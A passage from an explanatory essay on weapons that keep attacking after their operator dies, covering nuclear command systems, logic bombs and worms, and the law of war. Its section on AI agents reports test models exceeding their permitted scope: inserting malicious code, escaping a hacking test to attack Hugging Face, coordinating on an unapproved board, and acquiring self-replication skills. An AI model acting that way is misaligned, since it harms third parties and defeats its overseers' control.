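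Mexico then took the question to the United Nations, where the General Assembly adopted the resolution *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (UN General Assembly, 2025) on 1 December 2025 by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions. According to the United Nations, the Assembly demanded that "human control and oversight is maintained" over nuclear command systems, including those that use AI, until states have eliminated all nuclear weapons. Such resolutions do not bind states.

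No nuclear-weapon state voted for the resolution, according to *Global Governance of the AI Nuclear Nexus* (2026), an analysis from the Singaporean research institute RSIS. *First Committee Monitor, Vol. 23, No. 6*, a newsletter from the disarmament group Reaching Critical Will, records Russia, France, Israel and North Korea among the opponents at the committee stage. The United States also voted against it.

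So France and the United States had opposed a demand for something they had already promised. The most likely reason is that they dislike the UN making rules about their weapons, not that they want automatic launch. The American delegation objected to "creating a global governance regime" in response to a companion resolution about military AI in general, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*. Their votes do not cancel their earlier pledges, but make them look less secure.

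RSIS nevertheless thinks the resolution gives states a useful forum for further talks. *The UNGA Blueprint on AI in NC3* (2026), from the Indian think tank Observer Research Foundation, is more guarded. It lists rivalry, uneven commitments and the divide between nuclear and non-nuclear states as limits on the resolution. That divide was plain at a UN conference in December 2026, where the 75 countries that have joined the treaty banning nuclear weapons called on nuclear-armed states to ensure human control. All nine nuclear-armed states boycotted the conference, according to *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons*, an Associated Press report published by WPXI.

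Russia and North Korea, which have the best-known arrangements for retaliating after their leaders' deaths, have made no public promise comparable to the one from 2022, and North Korea's law provides for automatic retaliation. India, Pakistan and Israel do not appear to have made such a promise either.

The wording of the promises leaves states a lot of room. Biden and Xi mentioned only the decision to use nuclear weapons, so a state could automate its early-warning system, the step that worries Podvig most, and still comply as long as a leader approved the result. The American, British and French wording also covers actions that inform the decision. But all of these pledges seem to allow pre-delegation, and even Perimeter might be allowed if Hoffman is right about the three officers. Outsiders also can't check which mode a command post is in. And because the pledges cover only nuclear weapons,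 a state could keep all of them and still deploy a non-nuclear weapon like the drone on the roof.

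## Can attack software keep running without its maker?

The drone on the roof lasts only as long as its battery, and Perimeter needs crews, spare parts and a working bunker. A program needs much less from its maker because it runs on a computer that somebody else maintains and pays to power, perhaps in a country its maker has never visited. It can also copy itself, so by the time technicians delete it from 100 computers, it may already be on another 100.

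A logic bomb is code that stays inactive in a computer system until a condition is met, such as a particular date, and then does damage. If the condition is a sign that its maker has gone, the logic bomb is the software version of the triggered case. A worm is a program that copies itself from one computer to another. It becomes an abandoned weapon if it keeps spreading after its makers have lost interest, gone to prison or died. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons excludes cyber systems, so its categories fit these programs only by analogy.

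### The programmer at Eaton

In probably the closest real case to a weapon that attacks when its operator dies, the operator only lost access to a computer network. Davis Lu was a software developer for a company in Beachwood, Ohio, from 2007 to 2019. The US Justice Department does not name the company, but The Hacker News' *Kill-Switch Malware* (2025) relays local reporting that it was Eaton. After a 2018 reorganisation reduced his responsibilities and his access to the company's systems, Lu began to sabotage them. By 4 August 2019 he had planted code that would lock out all users if the company disabled his account.

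The company disabled it on 9 September. The code affected thousands of users around the world, and Lu's sabotage cost the company hundreds of thousands of dollars, according to the Justice Department's *Chinese National Who Deployed "Kill Switch" Code on Employer's Network Sentenced*. A jury convicted him in March 2025 of intentionally damaging protected computers, and in August a judge sentenced him to four years in prison. (Prosecutors called the code a "kill switch", though the phrase more often means a way to stop a program.)

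The Justice Department has given two versions of what happened that September day. Its headquarters wrote that the company had placed Lu on leave, while prosecutors in Ohio wrote in *Chinese National Sentenced to Prison for Deploying Destructive Computer Code* that it had dismissed him. According to both announcements, he worked there until October 2019, which fits leave better. The code would have run in either case, and it would also have run if Lu had died and the personnel office had closed his account a week later.

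Lu's code had a much clearer signal than the drone on the roof, because an account is either active or disabled. But a disabled account would still have been poor evidence of death. Suppose, hypothetically, that 100 of a company's 1,000 employees leave each year and 2 die while still employed. A program that treated every disabled account as a death would be correct in about 2 of every 102 cases. This was not a problem for Lu, because he seems to have wanted to retaliate for losing his access.

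Once the code had run, Lu presumably could not have stopped it, since his employer had just taken away his access. The employer could, because it owned the computers and had staff who could look for the cause. A logic bomb is seriously limited because it stays in the system where its author put it, and the victim usually controls that system.

### A worm with no one in charge

Conficker, a worm that attacked Windows computers, had no such limit. It appeared in November 2008 and infected millions of machines in more than 190 countries. It joined them into a botnet, a network of hijacked computers that take instructions from whoever controls it. In January 2009 the worm got into the French Navy's network and grounded aircraft at several bases because crews could not download their flight plans.

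Security companies and the organisations that manage internet addresses worked together to block the places where machines infected with Conficker looked for instructions. They later said their biggest success was keeping the author from taking control of the botnet, and their biggest failure was not cleaning the infected machines. According to *Post-mortem of a Zombie*, the attackers abandoned Conficker, yet nearly a million machines were still infected six years after defenders had taken over its communications.

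Several countries set up national centres to help people clean infected computers, but the study found they had no visible effect. Conficker infections seemed to disappear even more slowly than Windows XP computers went out of use. Some internet providers may have decided that a botnet without a controller was not worth cleaning up. This was partly reasonable, because Conficker did little without instructions except spread, but some of the same machines also carried another botnet, GameOver Zeus.

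Some of these old infections are still running. *We Wrote an Academic Paper on Conficker in 2026* (2026), a blog post by a security specialist who wrote the paper with Jan Hoff of the company Dragos, describes industrial sites that have just begun to monitor their networks for the first time in years. It is not uncommon for them to find between 10 and 70 separate worms. The computers are too old for modern security software, and the owners cannot shut them down because the plant depends on them. Some clean-ups have gone so badly that they nearly put the owners out of business. This is one practitioner's experience, probably of sites that had asked for help, so it is weak evidence of how common the problem is. It does suggest that removing abandoned attack software, like removing mines, can be risky.

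### Why Mozi has not died out

Mozi, a botnet of home routers, video recorders and similar devices, appeared in 2019 and has been slow to fade since the reported arrest of its makers in 2021. The Record's *Mozi botnet authors arrested in China* says Chinese police made the arrests, but the claim comes from Netlab, a Chinese security research group, and the authorities published no details. Infected devices pass the program and its instructions directly to one another, so there was no central computer to switch off. A researcher at the security firm Radware predicted that the botnet would die out slowly as owners restarted, updated or replaced their devices.

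In late 2023, somebody sent out an update designed to remove Mozi. Nearly two years later, *MoZombie*, by Mohammed, Smaragdakis and Griffioen, still found about 12,500 infected devices on an average day. That is well below the 160,000 a day that Netlab reported at the peak in 2020, but not far below the roughly 17,000 another study counted in 2022. These comparisons are rough because the studies used different methods. The number stayed fairly stable over the ten months that *MoZombie* covers.

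Half of these infections lasted less than about ten and a half hours, but the botnet persists because infected devices keep infecting others. In September 2025 the count at one Pakistani internet provider jumped from 4 to more than 1,000, perhaps because customers had connected old devices with known flaws. Unlike a minefield, which grows only if somebody lays more mines, Mozi can spread whenever somebody plugs in an old router.

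Mozi may still have an operator. The newest security flaw it exploits has a catalogue number from 2022, after the reported arrests. Somebody may have kept updating the program, or attackers may have used the flaw before anyone catalogued it. Whoever sent the update in 2023 also had some way to control the devices. But Mohammed and colleagues saw no new versions or instructions during their study. Many devices were still trying to report to an address that appears to be offline, and the researchers warn that the original controllers could revive the network if they came back.

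### Stuxnet's expiry date

Stuxnet was a worm built to damage centrifuges in Iran's uranium programme. According to Securelist's *The Day The Stuxnet Died*, its makers released the first known version on 23 June 2009 and set the worm to stop copying itself to memory sticks on 24 June 2012. Each copy checked the date on its own computer, so it would have stopped spreading on schedule without any message from its makers, even if they had all died by then.

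But the date only stopped the worm from copying itself. Liam O Murchu of the security company Symantec said in Defense One's *Stuxnet's kill switch seen as unusual feature* (2012) that the code would still run. Eric Byres, an industrial security specialist, told TechNewsWorld that the worm was "more like neutered, rather than dead", because a copy that had already reached a centrifuge's control equipment would keep doing damage. The worm could presumably also keep copying itself on a computer whose clock was wrong.

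The stop date probably did little to end the outbreak. Researchers discovered Stuxnet in 2010, and Byres thought it had more or less stopped spreading within a month because antivirus companies could recognise it. An earlier version had a stop date in July 2009, but Symantec still detected a small number of dormant infections when it analysed that version later, so somebody still has to find the remaining copies, as with self-destructing submunitions.

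O Murchu said that planned shutdowns are very unusual in malicious software. SecurityWeek mentions two other programs that targeted Iran. Duqu had a lifespan of 30 days, and Flame's controllers sent a command to erase it shortly after it was discovered. Duqu's limit would still work if its makers were dead, but Flame's command needed living controllers and a working connection, so it would not have worked in either the triggered or the abandoned case.

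### A stop that anyone could use

WannaCry was ransomware, a program that locks a victim's files and demands payment. On 12 May 2017 it hit more than 200,000 computers in at least 100 countries and badly disrupted British hospitals, according to *Investigation* (2017), a report by the National Audit Office, the United Kingdom's public spending watchdog. That evening a researcher, whom The Independent names as Marcus Hutchins, halted it. The program was written to stop if a certain web address was in use, and Hutchins had put that address into use, apparently without knowing that this would stop the program.

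Hutchins had no connection with WannaCry's makers and did not need their help, so a shutdown like his is far more useful than Flame's if the makers are dead or in hiding. The National Audit Office says that WannaCry stopped locking devices, but this did not help anyone whose device was already locked. Health service staff worked through the weekend to fix their systems and prevent a fresh wave on the Monday. A computer that could not reach the web address would not have been protected either.

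If a stranger can stop the weapon, so can an enemy who finds out how, and the weapon then becomes useless to the army that launched it. The makers could instead require a secret key, but if only one person has the key and that person dies, nobody can use the stop. They could leave a copy with a deputy or a government office, which would be a kind of pre-delegation, though of the authority to end an attack rather than start one. An expiry date doesn't require anyone to hold a key, but it can't be moved forward if a ceasefire is reached first.

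### What AI agents change

Lu's code could do only what he had written it to do. An AI agent, a program that uses an AI model to plan and carry out tasks on a computer, can choose its next step as it goes. If its first attempt fails, it can try something its operator never thought of. An agent pursuing a hostile goal after its operator died would therefore be less predictable than a logic bomb.

A worm like Mozi keeps trying the same old flaws, so it can infect fewer devices as they are repaired, whereas an agent could in principle look for new flaws. Unlike a mine, an agent could also read the news, and might learn that its operator had died or that the war was over. It is much less certain that it would then stop, because it would have to interpret the wishes of somebody who could no longer correct it.

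The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests some of the skills an agent would need to copy itself to new computers and keep running there. Success rates in these tests rose from under 5% to over 60% in two years, according to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds*. The tests cover separate tasks, such as obtaining computing power, in a closed environment that simulates some outside services. AISI concludes that a model that cannot do all of these tasks probably cannot replicate by itself, but one that can might still fail to combine them.

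Retries can greatly increase an agent's chance of replicating. Suppose, for illustration, that replication takes four stages and an agent succeeds at each one 60% of the time. It will complete all four about 13% of the time. If it can attempt each stage three times, and the attempts are independent, the figure rises to about 77%. Real attempts are less independent, because an agent that fails an identity check for lack of documents will fail again for the same reason. Each failure may also alert somebody.

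AISI thought that models were unlikely to succeed in real-world conditions, partly because they struggled to gain and keep access to new computing resources. It also had no evidence of models trying to replicate spontaneously. That is less reassuring if the operator is dead, because they could have told the agent to replicate before dying. AISI's detailed published results are from the third quarter of 2025, and newer models may well do better.

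There is more recent evidence that agents sometimes do things their operators have not authorised. *UK AI tests find Claude & GPT-5.6-Sol rogue actions* (Lagonsin, August 2026) reported on AISI's review of 122 test runs with seven models, which found 19 actions outside the permitted scope in 10 of the runs. In the most serious incident, a model tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project. AISI had deliberately made the conditions permissive, with internet access and without the usual filters against misuse, so the rate of about 8% of runs is weak evidence about ordinary use.

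A much larger incident had happened in July, when OpenAI agents broke out of a test of their hacking skills and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The research institute METR found that roughly 700 agents took part over six days, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026). About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unapproved message board. Fortune (2026) reported that the agents had been looking for answers that would help them pass the test, and that OpenAI had found no malicious intent.

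Nobody had told the agents to attack Hugging Face to reach their goal. This is strong evidence that agents can exceed their instructions, even in large numbers. It is much weaker evidence that they could keep going without an operator, because OpenAI was running them and could presumably shut them down. But agents whose operator isn't paying attention are effectively running without one, and OpenAI missed or failed to act on several warning signs before the breach, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

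### What stops an agent

Mozi can run on a home router, but a capable AI model generally needs expensive chips that somebody has to own or rent. If the operator uses the model through its developer's online service, the developer can close the account, which stops every agent that depends on it, whether or not the operator is alive. If the operator has downloaded a model that anyone may copy, the developer cannot withdraw it, but whoever owns the computers can still switch them off. Stopping these agents will become harder if capable models become small enough to run unnoticed on ordinary machines.

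An agent can run only while there is money to pay for it, much as a drone can fly only while its battery lasts. If an operator dies leaving $3,000 in an account and the agent costs $20 a day to run, it will stop after 150 days, or sooner if the bank learns of the death and freezes the account. An agent that could earn or steal money would last longer, but in early tests models struggled to pass the identity checks that financial and computing companies use.

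An agent also needs credentials, such as passwords and access keys, which can expire or be cancelled. Closing a dead employee's accounts will usually stop whatever was running under them. At Eaton, however, disabling the account started the attack. An employer with any reason for suspicion should therefore find out what software depends on an account before closing it.

These limits take effect slowly if nobody is looking for the agent. A cloud company will probably notice an unpaid bill within weeks, but it has little reason to investigate a customer whose bills are still paid from a dead person's account. A program on a forgotten office computer may not produce a bill at all. The factories that found dozens of old worms had been powering the infected computers for years.

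## What does the law of war require when no one can call off an attack?

The law of war has had a rule about losing control of a weapon since *Hague Convention VIII relative to the Laying of Automatic Submarine Contact Mines* (1907). The convention bars unanchored mines that explode when a ship touches them, unless they become harmless within an hour of leaving the control of whoever laid them. It also bars anchored mines that stay live after breaking loose, and torpedoes that stay live after missing their target.

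The hour starts when control ends. For a drifting mine, that is usually when it enters the water, because nobody can steer it after that. An operator can control a drone long after launch. If the rule covered drones, the hour would begin when the shell hit the cellar, and the drone would easily meet the limit because it has only about ten minutes of battery left. A Harpy whose operator died just after launch would not meet it, since it can search for more than two and a half hours.

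The convention covers only contact mines and torpedoes, so it does not bind anyone who launches a drone. But it shows how states responded when weapons that their operators could no longer control first killed large numbers of bystanders.

### Why states agreed to one hour

During the Russo-Japanese War of 1904–05, the two navies anchored about 3,000 to 5,000 mines around Port Arthur, in northern China. The mooring chains corroded or wore through, especially in winter storms. If a chain broke near the mine, the mine floated on the surface, where a lookout could see it in calm weather. If the chain broke near the seabed, its weight held the mine just below the surface, out of sight.

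A US Navy memorandum enclosed with the US Department of State's *The Secretary of State to the French Chargé d'Affaires* (1906) describes an American squadron that passed safely along the Chinese coast in September 1905, the month the Russo-Japanese War ended. An hour later, a merchant steamer on the same course hit a drifting mine and sank in ten minutes, killing 16 people. China told the Hague conference that mines had killed hundreds of its fishermen and sailors, according to *The Peace Conference* (Press, 1907), a New Zealand newspaper report.

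The American letter argued that countries at war should use mines only if they kept "reasonable control" over where the mines were dangerous and for how long. It rejected the idea that a country could lay whatever mines it liked and pay for the damage afterwards, because nobody could prove whose mine had sunk a particular ship.

The US Navy wanted to ban unanchored mines altogether. Its acting secretary, Truman Newberry, warned that if a treaty allowed mines that went dead after "a limited time", countries would disagree about what the phrase meant. The Spectator (1907) reported that Russia and Japan also wanted to ban floating mines. Britain proposed to outlaw contact mines in the open sea. According to a view cited in *Naval mines* (2017), this would have helped preserve its naval dominance. Weaker navies needed mines to hold off stronger ones, and most states refused to give mines up.

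The one-hour limit was a compromise. Chatham House's *International Law Applicable to Naval Mines* (2014), which summarises a workshop of legal experts, explains that the limit gives a warship time to escape a pursuer and then protects innocent ships that pass later. The conference set a specific time limit only for drifting mines. For anchored mines, states promised to do their utmost to make them harmless "within a limited time", the phrase Newberry had warned about.

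### How well they kept the rule

The convention had large gaps. Countries could keep using older mines until they converted them, which they had to do only "as soon as possible". It also applied only if every country fighting in a war had joined. Russia never joined, so the convention did not strictly bind Britain or Germany in the First World War. According to Merrill's *Sea Mines, The Submarines' Adversary and Weapon*, France and Germany had in any case rejected the article against mining a coast solely to stop merchant ships.

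In September 1914 a British minister, Lord Wimborne, told the House of Lords that there were great quantities of mines in the North Sea, many on trade routes. The newspaper report *Mines and Humanity* blamed Germany and relayed the government's view that the mining was out of harmony with the "spirit" of the convention. The government chose that word carefully, since the letter of the convention probably did not apply. This is one side's account, but the scale of the mining is not in doubt. By Merrill's figures, more than 300,000 mines sank or damaged over 950 ships in that war. Levie (1972), in *Mine Warfare and International Law*, concluded that both world wars had amply shown that the 1907 controls were insufficient.

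States did better at clearing mines, at least in one case. In 1918 American and British ships laid nearly 73,000 mines between Scotland and Norway, and minesweepers cleared them after the war. They found only 43% of the mines still in place. Some of the others had exploded prematurely, and the rest had presumably sunk or drifted off.

Lawyers disagree about whether the convention binds states that never joined it. Chatham House treats it as customary law, which binds every state because states generally follow it and accept it as law. Plotnikov (2025), in *International Law on Naval Mines*, doubts this because only 28 states ratified the convention and the International Court of Justice discussed it in two cases without calling it customary. He thinks the principles behind it do bind everyone, such as the duty to distinguish warships from merchant ships. This seems the more careful view,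 but those principles are too general for a navy to work out from them whether a mine may drift for one hour or six.

Drifting mines are still a problem. Navies have reportedly found more than 100 of them in the Black Sea since 2022 (Pedrozo, 2024, *Use of Naval Mines During an International Armed Conflict*). It is often impossible to establish whose they are, partly because, according to Ukraine's foreign ministry, Russia seized some Ukrainian mines in Crimea in 2014. The Americans described the same difficulty in 1906.

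### Time limits on land

*Amended Protocol II* to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), which states adopted in 1996, sets much more precise limits for anti-personnel mines that aircraft or artillery scatter from a distance. At most 10% of these mines may fail to self-destruct within 30 days. Each mine must also have a backup that deactivates it, so that at most 1 in 1,000 still works as a mine after 120 days.

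If an army scattered 10,000 such mines, up to 1,000 could therefore remain after a month, and up to 10 could still kill somebody after four months. If the two mechanisms fail independently, the standard allows the backup to fail in only 1 of every 100 mines that did not self-destruct. These figures are design standards, and self-destruct devices have sometimes failed much more often in war than in tests.

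The protocol allows armies to lay anti-personnel mines by hand without these devices if they fence and mark the area and have soldiers monitor it.

| Weapon | When it must become harmless |
|---|---|
| Drifting contact mine | within an hour of the end of control |
| Anchored contact mine | as soon as it breaks loose |
| Torpedo | when it has missed |
| Scattered anti-personnel mine | 90% within 30 days, 99.9% within 120 days |
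| Scattered anti-vehicle mine | when it no longer serves its military purpose, as far as feasible |
| Hand-laid anti-personnel mine in a guarded field | no fixed limit while the guard and fence remain |
| Loitering munition | no specific treaty rule |

The limit is an hour for drifting mines and 120 days for scattered landmines, a difference that makes sense given where the weapons go. A scattered landmine stays roughly where it fell, so the army can record the area and warn people away, while a drifting mine can end up anywhere. A drone that searches for targets is more like the drifting mine, and much faster, so the one-hour limit is probably the better guide to how long it should remain dangerous.

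More than 150 states went further and joined the Ottawa Convention of 1997, which bans outright any anti-personnel mine that explodes because of a person's presence or touch. The convention allows the same charge if a soldier watches and sets it off by command.

Five of Russia's neighbours have now left the convention. The withdrawals of Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania took effect in December 2025, Finland's in January 2026 and Poland's in February. Ukraine announced in 2025 that it was suspending the convention, but the convention has no provision for suspension, and a state at war cannot complete a withdrawal until the war ends. The five states that left are still parties to Amended Protocol II, so its limits of 30 and 120 days now matter much more to them.

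### Duties that apply to every attack

Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, sets no time limits, but it covers attacks with any weapon. Russia and Ukraine are parties to it. The United States and Israel are not, though they accept many of its rules as customary law.

Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires an attacker to aim only at fighters and military objectives, a duty lawyers call distinction. The rule of proportionality forbids an attack if the attacker expects it to cause civilian harm that is excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage. Under Article 57, the attacker must also take precautions, such as doing everything feasible to check that the target is military and choosing weapons that reduce the danger to civilians.

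Article 57 also requires armies to cancel or suspend an attack if it "becomes apparent" that the target is not a military one or that the harm to civilians would be excessive. This is the part of the article that matters most after an operator's death. Article 41 forbids attacks on people who are out of the fight, such as people who have clearly shown that they want to surrender and people left helpless by wounds. The ban applies if the attacker recognises their condition, or should recognise it in the circumstances. People lose this protection if they resume fighting or try to escape.

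Suppose the team in the cellar confirms that the truck is carrying ammunition and sees that the road is otherwise empty. So far, they have met their legal duties. The shell then kills them, and a minute later an ambulance full of patients stops beside the truck. A pilot who was still alive and saw the ambulance would have to call off the strike if the likely harm was now excessive. Lawyers disagree about what the law requires when the pilots are dead.

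### The case for judging the attack at launch

Some lawyers think an attacker can meet all these duties at launch by making sure that the weapon's effects are foreseeable and limited. The wording of Article 57 gives them some support, because a fact has to become apparent to somebody, and the ambulance's presence does not if nobody can see it. States have also never treated firing a shell as a violation merely because the gunner could not recall it. The legal scholar Tim McFarland, quoted in JURIST's *Autonomous Weapons Are Outrunning the Law That Governs Them*, sees no rule that necessarily precludes "a degree of reliance on machines".

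People may also make better decisions before a battle than during one. Those who program and activate a weapon usually have more time to think than those who supervise it. In *The Concept of "the Human" in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, Heller argues that supervisors tend to trust a machine too much, and that reminding them it can fail may make them trust it too little. In 1988 the crew of the American warship Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner after ignoring data from their combat system showing it was climbing. People are also bad at watching a screen for hours and then reacting within seconds, as supervisors must, and nobody could follow a large swarm.

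Heller therefore prefers what the engineer M. L. Cummings calls "meaningful human certification". People would choose a lawful target or type of target, then confirm before launch that the weapon can carry out the mission at least as well as human soldiers could.

This is a good reason not to expect too much of a tired supervisor. But a team that thinks calmly at launch still cannot know about an ambulance that arrives later, and even a poor supervisor could notice it. In the earlier invented example, something went wrong in 1 attack out of 50 during a drone's final minute, and in 1 out of 4 during an hour-long search. A supervisor who noticed only half of these problems would prevent a bad attack 1 time in 100 in the first case and 1 time in 8 in the second. Heller's argument is therefore fairly strong for short flights and much weaker for long searches.

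### The case for being able to intervene

Other lawyers think that someone must be able to stop the weapon for as long as it can attack. Article 57 opens by requiring "constant care" to spare civilians in military operations, which suggests that the duty continues after launch. It would also be odd if an army could build a drone without an antenna and then excuse itself because nothing could become apparent to it after launch.

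The JURIST commentary, by the law lecturer Elliot Winter, favours human supervision throughout the operation, with the ability to intervene. He cites a joint statement by the UN secretary-general and the president of the International Committee of the Red Cross that called for "timely intervention and deactivation". He also cites a survey by Amanda Musco Eklund, which found that experts ask for quite different things under this heading. Some want the operator to have enough time to intervene, while others want direct control "at all times". (The draft rules that states are discussing under the CCW include timely deactivation.)

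Saxon (2016), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems, Human Dignity and International Law*, wants designers to slow weapons down so that people can still apply the law while they operate. With a Harpy, he observes, the last human decision is the launch. (Its manufacturer told him in 2015 that a person always takes part in acquiring targets, but its own promotional material described the weapon as detecting and destroying radars autonomously.)

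Taken literally, a duty to keep control at all times would outlaw HARM missiles, most torpedoes and ordinary artillery, and states have shown no sign of accepting that. A more moderate duty would require an army to keep some control over a particular attack if it could feasibly do so. The Red Cross's study of customary law contains a similar rule, under which armies must do "everything feasible" to cancel an attack that has gone wrong. A data link is of little use on a missile that flies for four minutes towards a known radar, but very useful on a weapon that searches for two hours, despite its cost and the risk of jamming.

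What the law requires also depends on what counts as a single attack. If a Harpy's whole flight is one attack, the commander can weigh the likely civilian harm once, for the entire search area. If the attack is the dive on a particular radar, somebody should weigh the likely harm at that radar, but nobody does. The protocol defines attacks as "acts of violence against the adversary", which does not settle the question. But the longer a weapon searches and the more ground it covers, the less natural it is to call the whole flight one attack.

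According to Chatham House's summary, mines that can distinguish between targets need not become harmless when they break loose, because their owners should program them to attack only legitimate targets. That works as long as the list of legitimate targets stays the same. A mine that recognises enemy warships perfectly would still sink one after a peace treaty, when such ships are no longer legitimate targets.

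### When the operator dies during the attack

The continuing case, in which the drone flies on to the truck its team marked, is the easiest to defend. If an attack's legality is settled at launch, the team met its obligations. If the law requires feasible control, the team met that requirement too, since it had control until the enemy took it away. The strike would be unlawful only under the strictest reading of the law, which would also rule out any shell still in the air when its gunner dies.

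The team's deaths do not end the duty to cancel, because Article 57 binds the army as a whole. Suppose an officer at headquarters sees the ambulance on another drone's camera, and a second team can take over the dead team's drone. The officer and the second team must then stop the strike if it would do excessive harm. An army whose pilots face a unit like Rubicon can foresee that some of them will die while their drones are in the air, so there is a reasonable argument that planning for a handover is a feasible precaution, at least for longer flights.

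The law is less clear if the truck's driver gets out and raises his hands. Article 41 forbids making him the object of an attack, but the object of this attack is still the truck. The written rule on proportionality protects civilians, and lawyers dispute whether an attacker must also weigh harm to soldiers who have surrendered.

Article 41 applies much more directly to a drone that hunts people. In May 2023, near Bakhmut, a Russian soldier in a trench gestured to a Ukrainian drone that he wanted to surrender. The pilots spared him and dropped a note telling him to follow the drone. If the pilots had been dead, he would have depended on software that could recognise his gestures. Article 41 is probably best read to mean that an army should not send a weapon to search for people unless the weapon or a human can recognise when they surrender. Otherwise, an army could escape the article by sending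 weapons that cannot recognise surrender, then arguing that nobody was in a position to recognise it.

### When the operator's death starts the attack

The drone on the roof is hard to reconcile with any duty to keep control, because it attacks only when the people who could have called it off are dead or seem to be. The army could give a second team the power to stop it, but jamming that cut off the first team might well cut off the second too.

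If an attack's legality is judged only at launch, it depends on what the team could foresee when they armed the drone. They might foresee the effects well enough if it stayed armed for an hour beside a road that only military vehicles used. After three weeks, the front may have moved and farmers may have come back, so the team's check on the first day would be of very little use. To comply even on this more permissive view, they would have to keep checking the area and disarm the drone if they could no longer do so.

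An army doesn't necessarily break the law if its drone wrongly registers a silent operator as dead and attacks. An enemy ammunition truck is a lawful target whether the operator is alive or dead. If the army does break the law, it does so by attacking when nobody has checked what is on the road. Retaliation doesn't give an attacker extra rights either. If an armed group's leader arranged for his death to set off a drone attack on a city's residents, the attack would be illegal however reliably the system detected his death.

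Amended Protocol II does not fill this gap. It defines a mine as a munition placed on or near the ground that explodes because of the presence, proximity or contact of a person or vehicle. But a missing radio signal triggers the drone on the roof, which then flies to its target.

### When nobody is left to switch it off

An abandoned weapon is hard to defend on either view. Nobody can intervene once it is abandoned, and if it can attack for months, nobody can foresee who will be near it. An army can make the launch-time argument only if it gives the weapon an expiry date and a fixed area, as the mine rules do for mines.

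The law requires someone to clear weapons left after a war, though not always the side that left them. Under the 1907 convention, each country must remove its own mines, but if it laid anchored mines off an enemy's coast, it must say where they are, and the enemy clears its own waters. On land, the government that controls the territory is responsible for clearance, according to *CCW Amended Protocol II*, a summary from the UN's disarmament office (UNODA). A country that recovers its land may therefore have to clear weapons that an invader left there.

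Plotnikov applies the 1907 rule to sea drones. He imagines a drone anchored near an enemy coast, with software that recognises enemy warships, and argues that the state that put it there should have to remove it after the war. He knows of no other treaty with a similar duty, and he accepts that the comparison between drones and mines is open to dispute. The comparison works best for a drone that stays in one place. If the drone moves around, the state that launched it has no minefield to mark on a chart and may not know where to look for it.

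### A ceasefire while the weapon is still active

Suppose that, instead of an ambulance arriving, a ceasefire begins while the drone is flying towards the truck. Article 57 is little help here, because an ammunition truck is still a military objective while the war is only paused, and a strike on it may threaten no civilians. The duty to stop comes from the ceasefire agreement. If the war has ended altogether, there is no longer a right to attack enemy soldiers.

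The main general rules are in the Hague Regulations of 1907, which cover war on land. They require each side to notify its authorities and troops of an armistice "in good time", and fighting must stop on notification or at an agreed hour. A drone without an antenna cannot receive that notification.

The regulations also distinguish between breaches by one side and breaches by individuals. If one side seriously violates the armistice, the other may end it and, in an urgent case, resume fighting at once. If individuals violate it on their own initiative, the injured side may only demand their punishment and compensation for any losses. A strike by a drone whose team died before the ceasefire fits neither case well, because nobody decided to break the agreement and there is nobody to punish. The other side will see only that its truck has exploded, and may reasonably doubt the explanation that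 the drone's team was already dead.

A delay before the ceasefire starts can prevent some of these strikes. Germany and the Allies signed the armistice of 11 November 1918 shortly after 5 a.m., and it took effect at 11 a.m. A similar delay today would let the batteries of small drones already in the air run out. The two sides could base the minimum delay on the longest flight time of any weapon they could not recall. A six-hour delay would make no difference to a scattered mine that will stay active for another 120 days, and it would make the drone on the roof more dangerous, because a team that believes the fighting is over may switch off its transmitter and go home.

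The two sides have to exchange information about weapons that wait. The 1918 armistice gave the German command 48 hours to reveal the mines and delayed-action fuses that its troops had left on the ground they evacuated. The command could reveal only those that a living person knew about or that someone had recorded. If the team in the cellar never told anyone about the drone on the roof, their army could sign the same clause in good faith and still break the ceasefire.

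## Who is to blame, and is such a weapon wrong in itself?

Suppose the drone on the roof kills a truck driver during the ceasefire, and his family asks who is responsible. Investigators find that the team in the cellar set the drone to attack and understood what it would do, but all three died before the ceasefire began. Philosophers writing about autonomous weapons have mostly worried about the opposite situation, in which everyone involved is alive and nobody deserves the blame.

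### The responsibility gap

People usually blame the operator if a machine works as its manual describes, and the manufacturer if it doesn't. Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, explained that this is fair because people can only be blamed for what they can control, and the manual gives operators control by telling them what the machine will do. People who burn their house down with an ordinary candle are responsible for the fire, but if the candle explodes, its maker is responsible.

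Machines that keep learning after they leave the factory upset this arrangement. Matthias imagines a Mars vehicle that photographs the ground it crosses, remembers how difficult each stretch was, and uses this to choose its route. The vehicle then drives into a hole. No operator steered it there, and its programmers can say that their method was sound and that the vehicle acted on experience it had gathered on Mars. Nobody had enough control to deserve the blame, which Matthias calls a responsibility gap. He notes that society already uses taxes and insurance to share the cost of accidents that are nobody's fault.

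Sparrow, an Australian philosopher, applied the same idea to war in *Killer Robots* (2007). He imagined an aircraft with advanced AI that deliberately bombs soldiers who have laid down their weapons, perhaps because guarding prisoners would take too many resources. The programmers may have warned the army that the aircraft could attack the wrong people. If it has learned from experience, they had no more control over its choice than parents have over a grown-up child. The commander who sent it did not control the choice either, and punishing the machine makes no sense unless it can suffer. Sparrow compares such machines to child soldiers, who act too independently for a commander to control them but are too young to be blamed.

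The army would then have to either hold no one responsible for the deaths or punish an officer for something the officer could not control. Sparrow thinks both are unjust and concludes that armies should not use such machines.

Sparrow did not extend his argument to the fire-and-forget weapons of his day, which he thought raised no ethical questions beyond those of other long-range weapons. A drone that follows a fixed rule when it loses contact is much more like those weapons than like the aircraft in his argument, because whoever chose the rule knew what the drone would do, though not whom it would encounter.

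Heller objects that human soldiers leave the same gap. Suppose a soldier fires a missile at an ammunition depot with a few civilians nearby, and dozens more arrive while it is in the air. Neither the soldier nor anyone else has committed a war crime. Heller concludes that the gap is no reason to ban autonomous weapons unless they cause more of these blameless deaths than soldiers do. This seems right, though a weapon that searches for hours is more likely than the soldier's missile to cause such deaths.

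### A guilty person whom nobody can try

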